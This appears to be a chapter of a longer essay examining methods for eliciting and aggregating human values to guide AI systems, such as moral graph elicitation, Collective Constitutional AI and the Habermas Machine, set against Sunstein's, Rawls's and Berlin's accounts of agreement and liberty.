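The interviewer is a chatbot that ran on GPT-4 in the 2023 trial. It asks what a system like ChatGPT should consider when answering a contentious question. Most people reply with a goal, a rule or a slogan, so the designers gave the chatbot four lines of questioning to choose from.

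Suppose Martin's school used the same method for its phone policy, and he began with "Parents' rights!" The chatbot could ask what he pays attention to when he makes similar choices at home, and what good thing he wants the slogan to protect. It could ask for a story about a time when he acted on this value and what he noticed. If he can't think of one, it could ask about someone he admires and what that person would look out for.

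All four lead to what a person attends to when choosing. Klingefjord and colleagues take this focus from research that treats a choice as a series of smaller decisions, in which people keep or drop options as they notice things about them. A list of what Martin notices is therefore a fairly direct record of his criteria. He might mention moments when his daughter puts the phone down without being told, signs that she is hiding something, and whether the battery is charged.

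The chatbot then filters out any item that is merely a means to something else. It drops the battery, because Martin cares about it only so that the phone will work, and keeps the moments when his daughter shows self-control. A second prompt turns the remaining items into a values card, and Martin can ask for changes until he is satisfied.

Klingefjord and colleagues argue that values in this form are harder to fake than slogans, which anyone can repeat, because only people who have acted on a value know what to look out for when acting on it. This is plausible for sincere people, and the researchers limit their claim to them, leaving deliberate manipulation to other safeguards. The argument is less convincing when a language model does the interviewing, because the model can supply the details that the person lacks.

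Before Martin sees his card, the software looks for an existing card that expresses the same value. If it finds one, it shows him that card and asks how well it represents what he cares about. Two cards count as the same if people following them would attend to exactly the same things, each author would feel fully represented by the other's card, and the cards are about equally detailed. Both authors would also have to regard any remaining difference as an oversight. These conditions are demanding, but a language model decides whether two cards meet them. Without such merging, 500 people would produce nearly 500 cards, and hardly anyone would appear to share a value.

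The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, a design note from August 2023, also describes how the chatbot should handle people who arrive with hateful views. It gives "white supremacy" and "making the suckers pay" as examples of things that do not count as values. The chatbot is meant to keep asking until it finds a motive that the person endorses and others can relate to, such as "protecting my community" or "taking agency over my situation". Many people could approve of a card stating such a motive. But the card omits the claim that one race is superior, and the interview has given the person no reason to abandon that claim.

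In their 2023 report, Edelman and Klingefjord concede that some rules are not based on any underlying value. In those cases, they write, the chatbot tends to find something else that matters to the person. That may be useful to know, but it is not the reason for the rule.

### Stories about becoming wiser

The cards alone do not show which value should take priority, so the software groups cards that might be more or less wise versions of one another. GPT-4 then writes a story about a fictional person who used to live by one value and now lives by another.

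In one story from the trial, a parent's son refuses to do his homework. The "Inspiring Discipline" card lists role models, examples of discipline, strategies for instilling it and the sense of achievement that follows. The "Igniting Curiosity" card lists moments when someone's eyes light up, signs of real interest and chances to guide people towards their passions. The model first concludes that both values were really about achievement and personal growth. It then states the parent's insight that curiosity can drive growth more powerfully than discipline alone. Finally, it rewrites the items on the discipline card to fit the new value, so that the parent now finds role models among curious people too.

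Each participant sees three such stories, chosen because they resemble the participant's own value, and is asked whether the person in each story became wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues don't ask which value participants prefer, because a preference could reflect a shift in focus, where someone has only decided that something different matters. In their example, a parent shifts focus from igniting curiosity to fostering a healthy family environment. Both values are important, and neither makes the other unnecessary.

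If enough participants agree, the graph gains an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one. Every arrow carries a context, such as "when advising someone in distress", so a value can be wiser than another in one situation and less wise in a different one. The 2024 paper describes the requirement as a majority. The 2023 report gives a stricter rule. The designers drop an arrow if a substantial minority thinks it should point the other way, or if the answers have high entropy, which means they are spread widely across the possible replies (wiser, less wise, unrelated or unsure). An arrow can therefore be dropped even when hardly anyone supports the opposite direction, because too many people think the values are unrelated.

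The stories help participants understand an unfamiliar question and let them hear a reason before they vote, as in a good public meeting. But they also favour one answer, because the model writes each story to make the change look like a gain. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how far a convincing story can sway people. A story could also favour discipline by having a parent learn that curiosity fades in the second week of piano lessons and that discipline carries a child through until music becomes a pleasure. An arrow would be stronger evidence if the same people had read both stories, equally well told, and still favoured curiosity.

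### Ranking the cards with PageRank

Google's founders developed PageRank to rank web pages. A page gets a high score if other pages link to it, and a link counts for more when it comes from a page with a high score. Klingefjord and colleagues apply PageRank to values cards, with arrows in place of links.

For example, participants comparing four cards in a single context might judge A wiser than both B and C, and D wiser than A. Arrows then run from B and C to A, and from A to D. If each arrow counts as one vote, A has two votes and D has one.

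A card's PageRank is the share of time that a reader moving from card to card would spend on it. At each step, she follows an arrow with a probability of 0.85, the usual "damping factor", and otherwise jumps to one of the four cards at random. No arrow leads away from D, so from there she always jumps at random, which splits D's score equally among all four cards.

Every card gets the same base score, *b*, from random jumps, and B and C get nothing more. A also gets 0.85 of B and C's combined score, so its score is *b* + 0.85 × 2*b* = 2.7*b*. D also gets 0.85 of A's score, so its score is *b* + 0.85 × 2.7*b* = 3.295*b*. The four scores add up to 7.995*b*, which must equal 1, so *b* is about 0.125.

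| Card | Direct votes | PageRank |
|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 0.41 |
| A | 2 | 0.34 |
| B | 0 | 0.13 |
| C | 0 | 0.13 |

A gets the most votes, but D ranks highest under PageRank. Only one arrow points to D, but it comes from A, the card that B's and C's supporters were told to learn from, so D receives most of A's support.

The result depends on the damping factor. If we call it *p*, A's score is *b*(1 + 2*p*) and D's is *b*(1 + *p* + 2*p*²), so D wins only when *p* is greater than 0.5. Below that, the reader jumps away too often for A's support to reach D, and A wins. Whoever chooses *p* can therefore change the winner without changing anyone's vote. The 2023 design note proposes a similar adjustable setting for how far the ranking may move beyond the values people voted for directly, and says that a cautious setting might do more for the method's legitimacy.

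Klingefjord and colleagues want D to win because they think votes should build on one another. They compare this to filling an unusual job. An employer could ask everyone in the world to vote for a candidate. Alternatively, the employer could ask everyone to name the best person they know, then ask those people the same question, and so on. The second method is more likely to find a specialist whom few people have heard of.

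In the design note's example, Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's. The note suggests that since Alice regards Betty as wise on this matter, we may count Alice as a supporter of Carla's value too.

This is easy to accept if one person makes all the judgments. If D does everything A did for Alice, and A does everything B did, then by the definition of "wiser" she no longer needs B once she has D. But Alice never compared Betty's value with Carla's. She may admire Betty's patience with teenagers and think Carla's approach goes too far. Klingefjord and colleagues say their assumption seems to hold for one step, because most participants endorsed a neighbouring value that others had judged wiser than theirs. They say longer chains need more research.

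### Women who had considered an abortion

The main attraction of this ranking is that it might find expertise without anyone appointing experts. A plain vote lets the majority outweigh people with unusual experience. A panel of experts can give their views more weight, but the organisers have to know in advance who the experts are. The hope in the design note is that a doctor with an exceptional bedside manner, or people whom banks and insurers have turned away, would offer values that others recognise as wiser than their own.

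Klingefjord and colleagues tested this on the abortion question. They used a language model to find 60 conversations in which participants said they had had an abortion or considered one. These conversations produced 20 different values. The most common was "Informed Autonomy", which came up in about 13 conversations (22%). As the researchers added judgments from more participants, this value rose in the PageRank order. When they ranked the values by direct votes, its position slipped slightly.

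This is what the theory predicts, and the comparison with direct votes is useful because both rankings drew on the same participants. But the result covers only one card on one question. According to the abstract, the process "often" brings expert values to the top, and a single rise cannot show how often. The other 19 values came from women with the same kind of experience, so if experience is a sign of wisdom, whether those values also rose matters too. The result also cannot show that the ranking selects for experience. "Informed Autonomy" may have risen because it appeals to people who have never faced the decision.

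### The trial

The trial involved 500 Americans, recruited through the online platform Prolific to match the population by age, sex and political affiliation. They chose among three questions that the researchers expected to divide them. One came from the Christian girl considering an abortion, one from the parent of the ten-year-old who would not do his homework, and one from a user who wanted a description of the weapons the January 6th rioters used.

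Participants took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% of them reached a values card, including people who started from slogans such as "Abortion is murder". After merging, the graph contained 85 values and 100 arrows. The completion time and rate show that ordinary people can get through the procedure quickly, but not that each card was accurate, since the chatbot's task was to keep going until it had one. Participants rated the process highly, but it had not yet affected them. The 2023 report predicts that satisfaction will fall once a moral graph has consequences that some people dislike.

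The judgments were also mostly consistent with each other. The researchers found only one small cycle, in which the arrows lead back to where they started, and ignored its arrows when they ranked the cards. In the 2023 report, 71 possible arrows had received enough votes to consider, and two of them were eliminated because participants disagreed about their direction. According to the 2024 paper, the graph gives no recommendation in about 4% of cases.

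Klingefjord and colleagues give several explanations for this harmony. Often one side of a conflict is only a slogan, and the value behind it does not clash with anything. Sometimes both values are sound but belong to different contexts, or participants accept a third value that balances the two. When none of this works, the method leaves the conflict out.

Its design also makes open conflict less likely to appear. Eighty-five cards can form 3,570 pairs, and 100 arrows connect at most 3% of them directly. Before anyone voted, a language model chose which pairs might be versions of each other. Two cards with opposing views of abortion would have been poor candidates for a story about someone growing wiser, so participants may never have had the chance to disagree about them.

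Another experiment tested whether the cards were useful beyond the question that had produced them. Participants saw six cards, some from their own scenario and some from the other two, and chose those that would be wise to apply. They selected 38.2% of the cards from their own scenario and 38.3% of those from the others. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that values generalise. That may be right, but the software had picked the six cards for their similarity to each participant's own value, so cards obviously about another subject were less likely to appear. The result is also in tension with the claim that values are highly contextual. If a card about advising on homework seems equally wise for a question about rioters' weapons, it may be too general to be much help in either case.

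The trial ended once the graph was built. Klingefjord and colleagues sketch how a company could use it to train a chatbot, by identifying the context of each message, finding the top-ranked card for that context and rewarding answers that follow the card. They left it to later work to train the chatbot and find out whether people would like it.

### Thick models of value

In December 2025, Edelman, Lowe, Klingefjord and a large group of other researchers made a broader case for this approach. They called for "thick models of value", ways of recording values that include some account of what a value is and how values relate to each other. They contrasted these with preference rankings and with plain text, such as a list of principles for a chatbot.

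They argue that plain text gives too little guidance when principles are applied to a new situation. Suppose a chatbot is instructed to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It could give the answers so that the student passes, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without solving the problems. The word "helpful" doesn't settle which it should do, and the chatbot may choose differently next time. A thicker record would connect helpfulness to learning and honesty, and specify which comes first in an exam.

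Economists have long known that preferences can mislead, and some have tried to correct for this by excluding choices influenced by addiction or by asking what people would want with full information. Edelman and colleagues reply that these corrections can't be based on preferences alone, because deciding what counts as full information and which influences are distortions requires a view of what is good for people.

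Edelman and colleagues also argue that anyone who elicits preferences already relies on a theory of value. A researcher could ask about endless comparisons, so she has to choose a few. To find out whether someone values integrity, she might ask whether he would tell a hurtful truth or keep a promise that had become a burden. But she can only know that these questions are about integrity if she already has a concept of it. They conclude that researchers should state their theory openly and stop pretending to be neutral.

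This is a good reply to anyone who says that a survey simply records what people want while a values interview imposes a philosophy, but the interview still imposes more than the survey does. A pollster's theory determines which questions Martin hears, and he can give whichever answer he likes. In moral graph elicitation, the theory also determines which of his answers count. If he says "parents' rights" because he thinks parents should make this decision, the interviewer is instructed to keep asking until he says something else.

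Edelman and colleagues compare their theory to a grammar, which constrains how people speak without telling them what to say. They describe four kinds of constraint:

- A model can limit what values are about or what form they take, as the filter for things that are not merely instrumental does.
- It can require a connection with real life, for example that a value came from facing moral situations, or that a community actually follows a norm.
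- It can apply a basic test of fitness, such as whether a consideration stays useful from many points of view, or whether people could justify a norm to each other.
- It can accept a value only as an improvement on another value, which is what the arrows in a moral graph record.

The comparison with grammar fits the last of these best, because participants decide what counts as an improvement. It fits the first less well, because a grammar lets people say that obedience to God matters more than personal judgment, while a filter on form can turn that statement into a card about finding wise mentors. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples, of which they present moral graph elicitation in the most detail.

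Some of their proposals would bring the method back to negotiation. They expect AI systems to bargain on behalf of people and companies, and suggest that these systems could commit to values as well as terms, so that each could predict how the other would behave in situations the contract doesn't cover. They list as an open question how to stop a negotiator from falsely claiming to have principles. It would have been hard, for example, to stop Lax and Sebenius's divorcing husband from professing a sudden love of fatherhood.

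### Culture and power

Klingefjord and colleagues say that their results may not carry over to countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. The design note had already raised a related worry, that people who are more educated or speak better English might end up with better cards from the interview, while others become frustrated and leave. The method also takes more effort than a ballot, because people have to reflect on their values and put them into words.

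The definition of a value may suit some cultures better than others. When an American says the girl should follow her religious leader, the interviewer looks for the good that the rule serves, and can reasonably guess that it is wise advice. In a community where obedience is part of living well, looking for a good behind the rule could lead people away from what matters to them. Translating the interview would not solve this, because the problem is what the interviewer looks for.

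In the design note, the designers write that the method suits questions with a wise answer that no individual could find alone. They advise against using it to decide who should win and who should lose, and they built the interview to steer people away from group interests. Klingefjord and colleagues expect conflicts over power to show up as cycles, with arrows pointing in both directions because each group will claim that its own value is wiser. The method then gives no ranking, and they suggest holding a vote or giving people separate chatbots.

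Cycles can only reveal a conflict between groups that are both large enough to affect the arrows. Suppose half the parents at a school think that firm rules are wiser than trust and half think the opposite. Their judgments cancel out, and the designers can see that something is wrong. If 95% favour firm rules, the graph contains a single clear arrow, and the other 5% look like people who have not yet learned what everyone else knows. According to the design note, the process should resist attempts by a majority to use it against minorities. The rule that drops an arrow when a substantial minority objects gives some protection to a minority of a third, but very little to one of 5%.

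## The case for agreeing on outcomes and leaving reasons aside

A parent in that 5% might be quite willing to follow a school's firm rules, as long as nobody required her to agree that firm rules are wiser than trust. People who disagree deeply often act together this way, agreeing on what to do but not on why. Defenders of the practice think many agreements would collapse if anyone insisted on settling the reasons too.

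### Incompletely theorized agreements

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) calls an agreement "incompletely theorized" when people agree on a conclusion, and perhaps a modest reason for it, but not on a general theory that would explain it. For example, people can support the same law protecting endangered species even if some think humans have duties to nature, others want the species to keep ecosystems stable, and others think an obscure plant might contain a medicine.

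Such agreements can be more or less general. People can accept a broad principle but disagree about what it requires, as when people who all condemn murder disagree about abortion. They can also agree on who should win a particular case, and on a narrow rule for deciding it, while disagreeing about everything more general. Sunstein is mainly interested in agreement on particular cases, because courts have to reach it every day.

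His argument starts with judges, who disagree about liberty and equality as other citizens do. They have many cases and little time, and they have to go on working together, so they can't delay rulings until they agree on one theory.

The next premise is that people can know something is true without knowing why. Everyone knows that dropped objects fall, but few people could explain why they do. Sunstein thinks the same is true of morality, so a person can be sure slavery is wrong without having a theory of what makes it wrong. If he is right, a judge who decides a case without a theory is not simply guessing.

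People who do have theories can also reach the same judgment for different reasons. Sunstein's example is *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision in which the US Supreme Court protected the right to abortion. Some people who thought the Court should keep the decision cited respect for precedent, while others cited women's equality or privacy.

Finally, Sunstein argues that insisting on a theory has drawbacks. A general theory of free speech, for example, is likely to be too crude to account for the many things people value in free speech. A judge who announces such a theory may attack a litigant's deepest commitments when she could have decided the case without mentioning them. She also makes defeat worse, because after a narrow ruling the losers "lose a decision, but not the world", and their own theory may still prevail in another case.

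Sunstein (1995) concludes in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that judges should use the lowest level of abstraction that will decide the case, and go higher only if they have to. He says that people who disagree about an abstraction should look for something more particular. A values interviewer instead moves toward abstraction, for example by asking people who disagree about phones what values lie behind their positions.

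The US Sentencing Commission shows how people can agree on outcomes without agreeing on reasons. Its seven members had to write guidelines for punishing federal crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed on the ranking. Others urged them to choose sentences that would deter crime, but nobody had evidence linking small changes in a sentence to the number of crimes. The commission gave up on both theories and based the guidelines mainly on average past sentences, departing from them only for specific reasons.

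The members got their guidelines, but they also took over whatever was wrong with the old sentences, which Sunstein admits may have reflected ignorance or prejudice. He also thinks some commitments deserve a direct challenge, such as those that deny that all human beings have basic dignity. And he sees no reason to keep grand theories out of democratic politics, where the women's movement and others have relied on them. His case is therefore stronger for a judge than for a school board, whose members can debate what education is for.

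### A commission that agreed on cases

The philosophers Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin had seen a similar pattern while working on a national commission on research with human subjects. Congress created it in 1974, after the press revealed that government researchers in Tuskegee, Alabama, had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Jonsen was one of the commission's eleven members, and Toulmin was a consultant. The commission had to say when researchers could experiment on people such as children and prisoners.

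In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), Jonsen and Toulmin recall that the commissioners mostly agreed while they discussed particular kinds of research. When individual members explained their votes, they appealed to different principles, and the agreement disappeared. Jonsen and Toulmin inferred that the commissioners were surer of the cases than of any principle, so their confidence could not have come from the principles. Jonsen and Toulmin used the episode to defend casuistry, which judges doubtful cases by comparing them with clear ones. Sunstein defends a form of casuistry in law.

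This is a lot to infer from one committee, described by two people who took part in its work. People are often bad at stating the principles they use, so the commissioners may have shared more than their explanations suggested. They also agreed on principles when these were broad enough. Their Belmont Report of 1979 named three (respect for persons, beneficence and justice) and is now much better known than their recommendations on particular kinds of research.

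The commissioners didn't always agree on particular cases either. The law professor David Louisell dissented from part of the commission's 1975 report on fetal research because it allowed some experiments on fetuses that were about to be aborted. Someone who believes that a fetus has the same rights as a child can't leave that belief aside when deciding what researchers may do to a fetus. Discussing a case in more detail won't help people agree if it depends on the belief that divides them.

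### Rawls's overlapping consensus

The political philosopher John Rawls wanted agreement more durable than the case-by-case kind. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) starts from the observation that free people will always hold different views about the meaning and purpose of life. He calls the most complete of these views "comprehensive doctrines", with religions and utilitarianism as examples, and thinks that only an oppressive state could get everyone to share one.

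Citizens might still share what Rawls calls a political conception of justice, a set of principles that applies only to a society's main institutions. In an overlapping consensus, they all support this conception, but each from a different doctrine. Rawls imagines a religious believer whose account of faith leads to toleration, a follower of Kant or Mill who values autonomy or individuality, and a third citizen who has no wider theory and thinks the political values are important enough on their own.

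This conception is "freestanding", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* explains. Its content comes from ideas already present in a democracy's public life, for instance in its constitution and famous court decisions, and not from a compromise between existing doctrines. The most basic of these ideas concern the freedom and equality of citizens and fair terms of cooperation.

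Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) treats Sunstein's idea as related to Rawls's but different. Sunstein says he is interested in people who agree on cases while disagreeing about principles, and that Rawls is more interested in the reverse. Rawls's citizens therefore have more in common. They hold some of the same political values, give them similar weight, and can justify laws to each other by appealing to them, leaving aside only their deeper reasons for holding those values. They also need shared rules for judging evidence, because otherwise they could not tell whether an institution met their principles. Sunstein doubts that real democracies have this much common ground, since their citizens also disagree about justice and many distrust abstractions altogether.

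Rawls contrasts an overlapping consensus with a *modus vivendi*, an arrangement that each side keeps only while it is advantageous, like a treaty between rival states. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century, for example, could accept toleration when neither was strong enough to suppress the other, but both believed that a ruler should repress heresy, so either would have abandoned toleration once it was dominant. In an overlapping consensus, a group that becomes dominant keeps the agreement because its own doctrine supports it.

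Anna and Martin's locked cupboard would probably fail this test. Martin accepted it because of the bus, so if parents who shared his views won a majority on the school board, he would have no principled reason to keep it. He might keep it anyway if he had come to believe that a school should give some weight to every family's concerns, whichever side has the votes.

### "Providing we are not asked why"

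People who favour leaving reasons aside often cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain took part in the discussions that preceded it at UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency. According to the Catholic Herald, he recalled in his book *Man and the State* that people with opposed ideologies had drawn up a list of rights and said "we agree on these rights providing we are not asked why".

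Maritain thought the reasons behind human rights mattered. Gardner, in *Nature and Rights*, explains that Maritain believed natural law was their one correct foundation and that materialist philosophies could not justify them. But Maritain also thought that people know the basic rules of natural law by inclination, before they have a theory, so a materialist could correctly judge that torture is wrong while misunderstanding why. Rawls similarly denies that his view requires doubt about religious or moral truth, since citizens can leave their deepest reasons out of an agreement and still be convinced of them.

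The history gives Maritain less support than the anecdote suggests. In The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018), the anthropologist Mark Goodale describes UNESCO's 1947 survey of thinkers. UNESCO sent out between 150 and 170 questionnaires and received about 60 responses. One respondent, the art historian Herbert Read, doubted that rights existed on a universal scale. Most members of the UN commission responsible for the declaration had not known about the survey, and the commission voted 8 to 4 against distributing UNESCO's report to member states or using it in the drafting.

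In *Introduction for Letters to the Contrary*, Goodale considers it implausible that the survey proved human rights universal. The survey is also little evidence of how governments came to agree. The UN General Assembly adopted the declaration with 48 votes in favour, none against and eight abstentions, six of them from communist governments. So agreement extended across many religions and philosophies, but several of the governments with the most opposed ideology abstained.

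Gardner adds that Maritain misdescribed what people had agreed on when he called the rights "practical conclusions", which people can reach from different premises. To Gardner, "editorials should not be censored" is a practical conclusion, while a right to free speech is a general principle from which someone might draw it. If she is right, agreement on the declaration is like agreement that murder is wrong among people who disagree about abortion. It is good evidence that people can share broad principles without sharing a foundation for them, but poor evidence that they will then agree on what to do.

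### Asking people which statements they accept

Researchers have built systems that search for such agreements among large numbers of people. Collective Constitutional AI, an exercise Anthropic published in 2023, was one of the first to use the result to train a chatbot. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants used Pol.is, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes.

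Pol.is sorts participants who vote alike into groups. The researchers found two groups and used a measure of cross-group endorsement to choose statements that had support in both. They merged similar statements, reworded them as instructions for comparing two answers, and trained a model on the list. The model did about as well in language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories.

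Voters never had to say why they agreed, which made it possible for 1,000 people to take part. But the selection also removed disputed statements, such as the one that a chatbot should put individual liberty before collective welfare, which divided the groups. Users can still ask questions that require choosing between the two, and the chatbot's answers will depend on the company's other training decisions, which nobody voted on.

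*Habermolt* (2026) points out that Pol.is mainly maps where people agree and disagree. The "Habermas Machine" is instead designed to write a single statement that a small group will accept. Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in 2024 in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, and named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. They tested it in Britain with 5,734 participants, on subjects such as immigration, the minimum wage and climate change.

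Each participant first writes an opinion. One language model drafts possible group statements, and a second model predicts how much each participant would endorse each one. The system uses these predictions to hold a simulated election among the drafts. The group then criticises the winning statement, and the system revises it and repeats the process.

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine's statements with statements by human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% of participants preferred the machine's. This is a modest lead over an even split, and the mediators were participants chosen for the role, not professionals. Agreement within the groups also rose by about eight percentage points. The revised statements took dissenting criticism into account, so the system had not gained approval just by ignoring the minority.

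However, approving a paragraph about immigration is easier than accepting an immigration policy, and participants didn't have to live with the result. According to *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), the system provides no information and only looks for common ground among people who are already informed. People who share a false belief about the minimum wage could therefore all endorse a statement that repeats it.

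Other critics question the goal of maximising consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes Volpe's objection that a system built for this goal may conflict with Habermas's own theory. On Volpe's reading, Habermas thinks people need some consensus before they can have the right kind of discussion, and does not want the discussion itself to aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that choosing what to maximise already expresses a view of what deliberation is for.

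*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) gives a partial answer. Common ground can include a statement of the form "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which the group can take into a vote or a negotiation. Such a statement would be more useful to Anna and Martin than a paragraph about the importance of both attention and trust. It would also change the test for the system, because a statement could succeed by describing the disagreement accurately even if nobody moved closer together.

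*Habermolt* points out that a model can read thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read drafts, write criticisms and come back for the next round.

### Scoring agreements clause by clause

Most real agreements have several parts, and people may dislike some of them and still accept the whole. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (Cavatorta and Rago, 2026) proposes a way to search the possible combinations of parts. The method records each side's reasons, but neither side has to accept the other's.

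Each of two people either wants or does not want each clause in a possible peace agreement. Each view has a strength between 0 and 1, which arguments on the person's own side raise and concessions to the other side lower. The view counts in favour of every agreement that treats the clause as the person wants, and against every other agreement. Software combines both people's views and scores an agreement above the neutral value of 0.5 if total support is greater than total opposition. Cavatorta and Rago call the agreements that score above 0.5 the zone of possible agreement.

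In Cavatorta and Rago's example, an Israeli wants Palestinians to recognise Israel and opposes a freeze on building settlements in the West Bank. A Palestinian wants the freeze and opposes recognition. They disagree about both clauses, but each makes some concession on what the other wants. Suppose the Israeli supports recognition with a strength of 0.6 and opposes the freeze with a strength of 0.3, while the Palestinian supports the freeze with a strength of 0.5 and opposes recognition with a strength of 0.3. These numbers are invented, but they produce the same rankings as the original example.

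| Agreement | Israeli | Palestinian | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition and freeze | 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Recognition only | 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 | −0.5 − 0.3 = −0.8 | 0.1 |
| Freeze only | −0.6 − 0.3 = −0.9 | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Neither | −0.6 + 0.3 = −0.3 | −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2 | −0.5 |

The agreement with both clauses comes first, although neither person wants both. It is a trade like the one over lessons and lunch.

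But recognition without a freeze is also in the zone, and the Palestinian ranks it last of all four. It qualifies because the method adds the two columns, so one side's enthusiasm can outweigh the other's rejection. The zone is also bound to be large, however hostile the two sides are. The scoring rule treats any agreement and its exact opposite as mirror images, so one of the two always scores above 0.5 unless they tie, and half of all possible combinations will usually count as possible agreements. Cavatorta and Rago mention a stricter variant that accepts only agreements that improve on the status quo for everyone. In the example, only the agreement with both clauses would pass.

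Cavatorta and Rago first tested the method on an earlier survey in which 1,152 Israelis and 1,152 Palestinians had ranked 64 agreements made from eight clauses. The survey had not recorded anyone's reasons, so they estimated the strength of each clause from people's choices. The method's ranking correlated moderately with the respondents' ranking (0.448). It was less accurate at identifying which agreements a majority preferred to the status quo. A majority of the pooled respondents preferred 56 of the 64, while the method ranked 63 above the status quo. The reported figures imply that those 63 included all eight agreements that the majority had not preferred, and that the one agreement left out was one the majority did prefer.

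The second test used reasons. A language model found 29 of them in published opinion polls, and the researchers checked each against its source. Freer access to holy sites, the one change both sides favoured, appeared in more of the zone's agreements than any other clause. This shows that the calculation works as intended, but the researchers did not ask any Israelis or Palestinians about the recommended agreements. The method also assumes that people report their reasons honestly, although anyone who hides a concession makes their opposition look stronger.

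### Vagueness, change and new cases

Gardner's complaint about the declaration applies to many agreements that leave reasons aside. The right to education in Article 26 calls for teaching that promotes tolerance, but the article also gives parents a prior right to choose their children's education. It does not cover cases where parents choose to have their children taught intolerance. Gardner argues that nobody can rank the two rights without some view of what is good for human beings. She draws on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who calls agreement on moral rules without such a view "a consensus of moral platitudes".

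Sunstein can reply that vagueness is sometimes worth having. Legislators have created regulatory agencies by agreeing that rules should be "feasible" or "reasonable", and might have created none if they had tried to define these words first. The drawback is that someone else, often an official who had no part in the agreement, defines them later. The complaint also has little force when people agree on particulars. A speed limit of 60 miles per hour is clear, and drivers don't need a shared theory of punishment to know when they have broken it.

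A clear agreement can still collapse when circumstances change. The judges who upheld *Roe* for different reasons kept it in force for decades, but the Supreme Court overruled it in 2022, after new justices joined. Rawls had this kind of shift in power in mind. Yet an agreement based on interests can last. The treaty between Egypt and Israel has lasted for more than forty years, although it looks more like a *modus vivendi* than an overlapping consensus.

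Different reasons can make an agreement weaker or stronger, depending on how many people it needs. Anna and Martin's bargain needs both of them, so it is at risk if either loses their reason for it. If the school bus is cancelled and Martin starts collecting his daughter himself, the return of her phone at four o'clock matters much less to him. But a law to protect endangered species needs only a majority. If scientists found that obscure plants were useless as medicines, people who cared about nature or ecosystems would still support the law.

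Sunstein also values agreements that leave room for change. A court committed to a complete theory of equality might find it harder to recognise a form of discrimination it had overlooked. Berg (2019) argues similarly in *Incomplete Ideal Theory* that people who disagree about the ideal society can use incompletely theorized agreements to make progress over time.

New cases are harder to deal with. Suppose a pupil at Anna and Martin's school arrives with a watch that can make calls, and the rule mentions only phones. Anna accepted the rule to prevent distraction, so she wants the watch locked away. Martin thinks a watch that can only call home distracts nobody. They never agreed on the rule's purpose, so they cannot use it to settle the question.

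Sunstein would have them reason by analogy. They might both accept that a diabetic pupil may keep a phone that monitors her blood sugar, and then ask whether the watch is more like that phone or like the phones in the cupboard. This is a definite question, and they may well agree on the answer. But to decide which similarities matter, they have to say something about why they made the exception for the diabetic pupil. Sunstein accepts that weak analogies can push people towards more general theories. He advises giving only as much of a reason as the case requires. For the watch, they might need to consider only whether it can show messages during a lesson.

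## The case for taking people at their word

Sunstein would settle the question of the watch without looking into Anna's and Martin's deeper reasons. Other writers have a stronger objection to looking behind what people say. They think a person's stated position has an authority that nobody else's restatement can have.

The main arguments for taking people at their word come from a philosopher of liberty, a critic of negotiation theory, an anthropologist and a political theorist, who were writing about different problems and do not form a single school.

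### Berlin's warning

Isaiah Berlin gave the classic warning in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969), which began as a lecture at Oxford in 1958. He distinguishes negative liberty, the area in which nobody interferes with a person, from positive liberty, the wish to be one's own master. Berlin thinks this wish may be harmless at first, but becomes a problem when people describe self-mastery as the victory of a "real" or "higher" self, which reasons, over a lower self driven by desire.

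Berlin accepts that it is sometimes right to make people do what they would choose if they knew more, for example to protect public health. Anyone who does this claims to know what people need better than they do, and may be right. The next step is to claim that people already want what they are being made to do, whatever they say, because their real selves want it. A ruler who takes that step can ignore people's wishes, or even torture them, and still claim to be carrying out their will. Berlin calls this a "monstrous impersonation" because it treats what people would choose if they were different as what they choose now.

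Berlin accepts that people can be "blind or ignorant or corrupt", and that others may sometimes overrule them, but he thinks those who do so should admit that they are limiting freedom. In a 1962 television interview, transcribed in the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he said there can be good reasons to limit freedom but added that "curtailing freedom isn't the same as freedom".

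The same honesty matters in smaller disputes. If the school overrules Martin and locks up the phones, everyone knows he has lost. If a mediator reports that all he really wanted was to reach his daughter after school, he seems to have won, but the mediator has left out his complaint that the school treats her as untrustworthy, which he never withdrew.

Mediation and chats with a language model involve no torture, and a values card that someone has freely approved is not an impersonation. The later stages of moral graph elicitation come closer to what Berlin feared. Under the design note, Alice would count as a supporter of Carla's value based on Betty's judgment. Alice might support it if she thought about it, but she hasn't done so yet.

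### Taylor's reply

Charles Taylor's reply to Berlin, *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1985), first appeared in 1979 in a book of essays in Berlin's honour. Taylor complains that people who attack positive freedom usually have an extreme version in mind, such as official communism. He defends a milder version, in which people are free to the extent that they have shaped their own lives.

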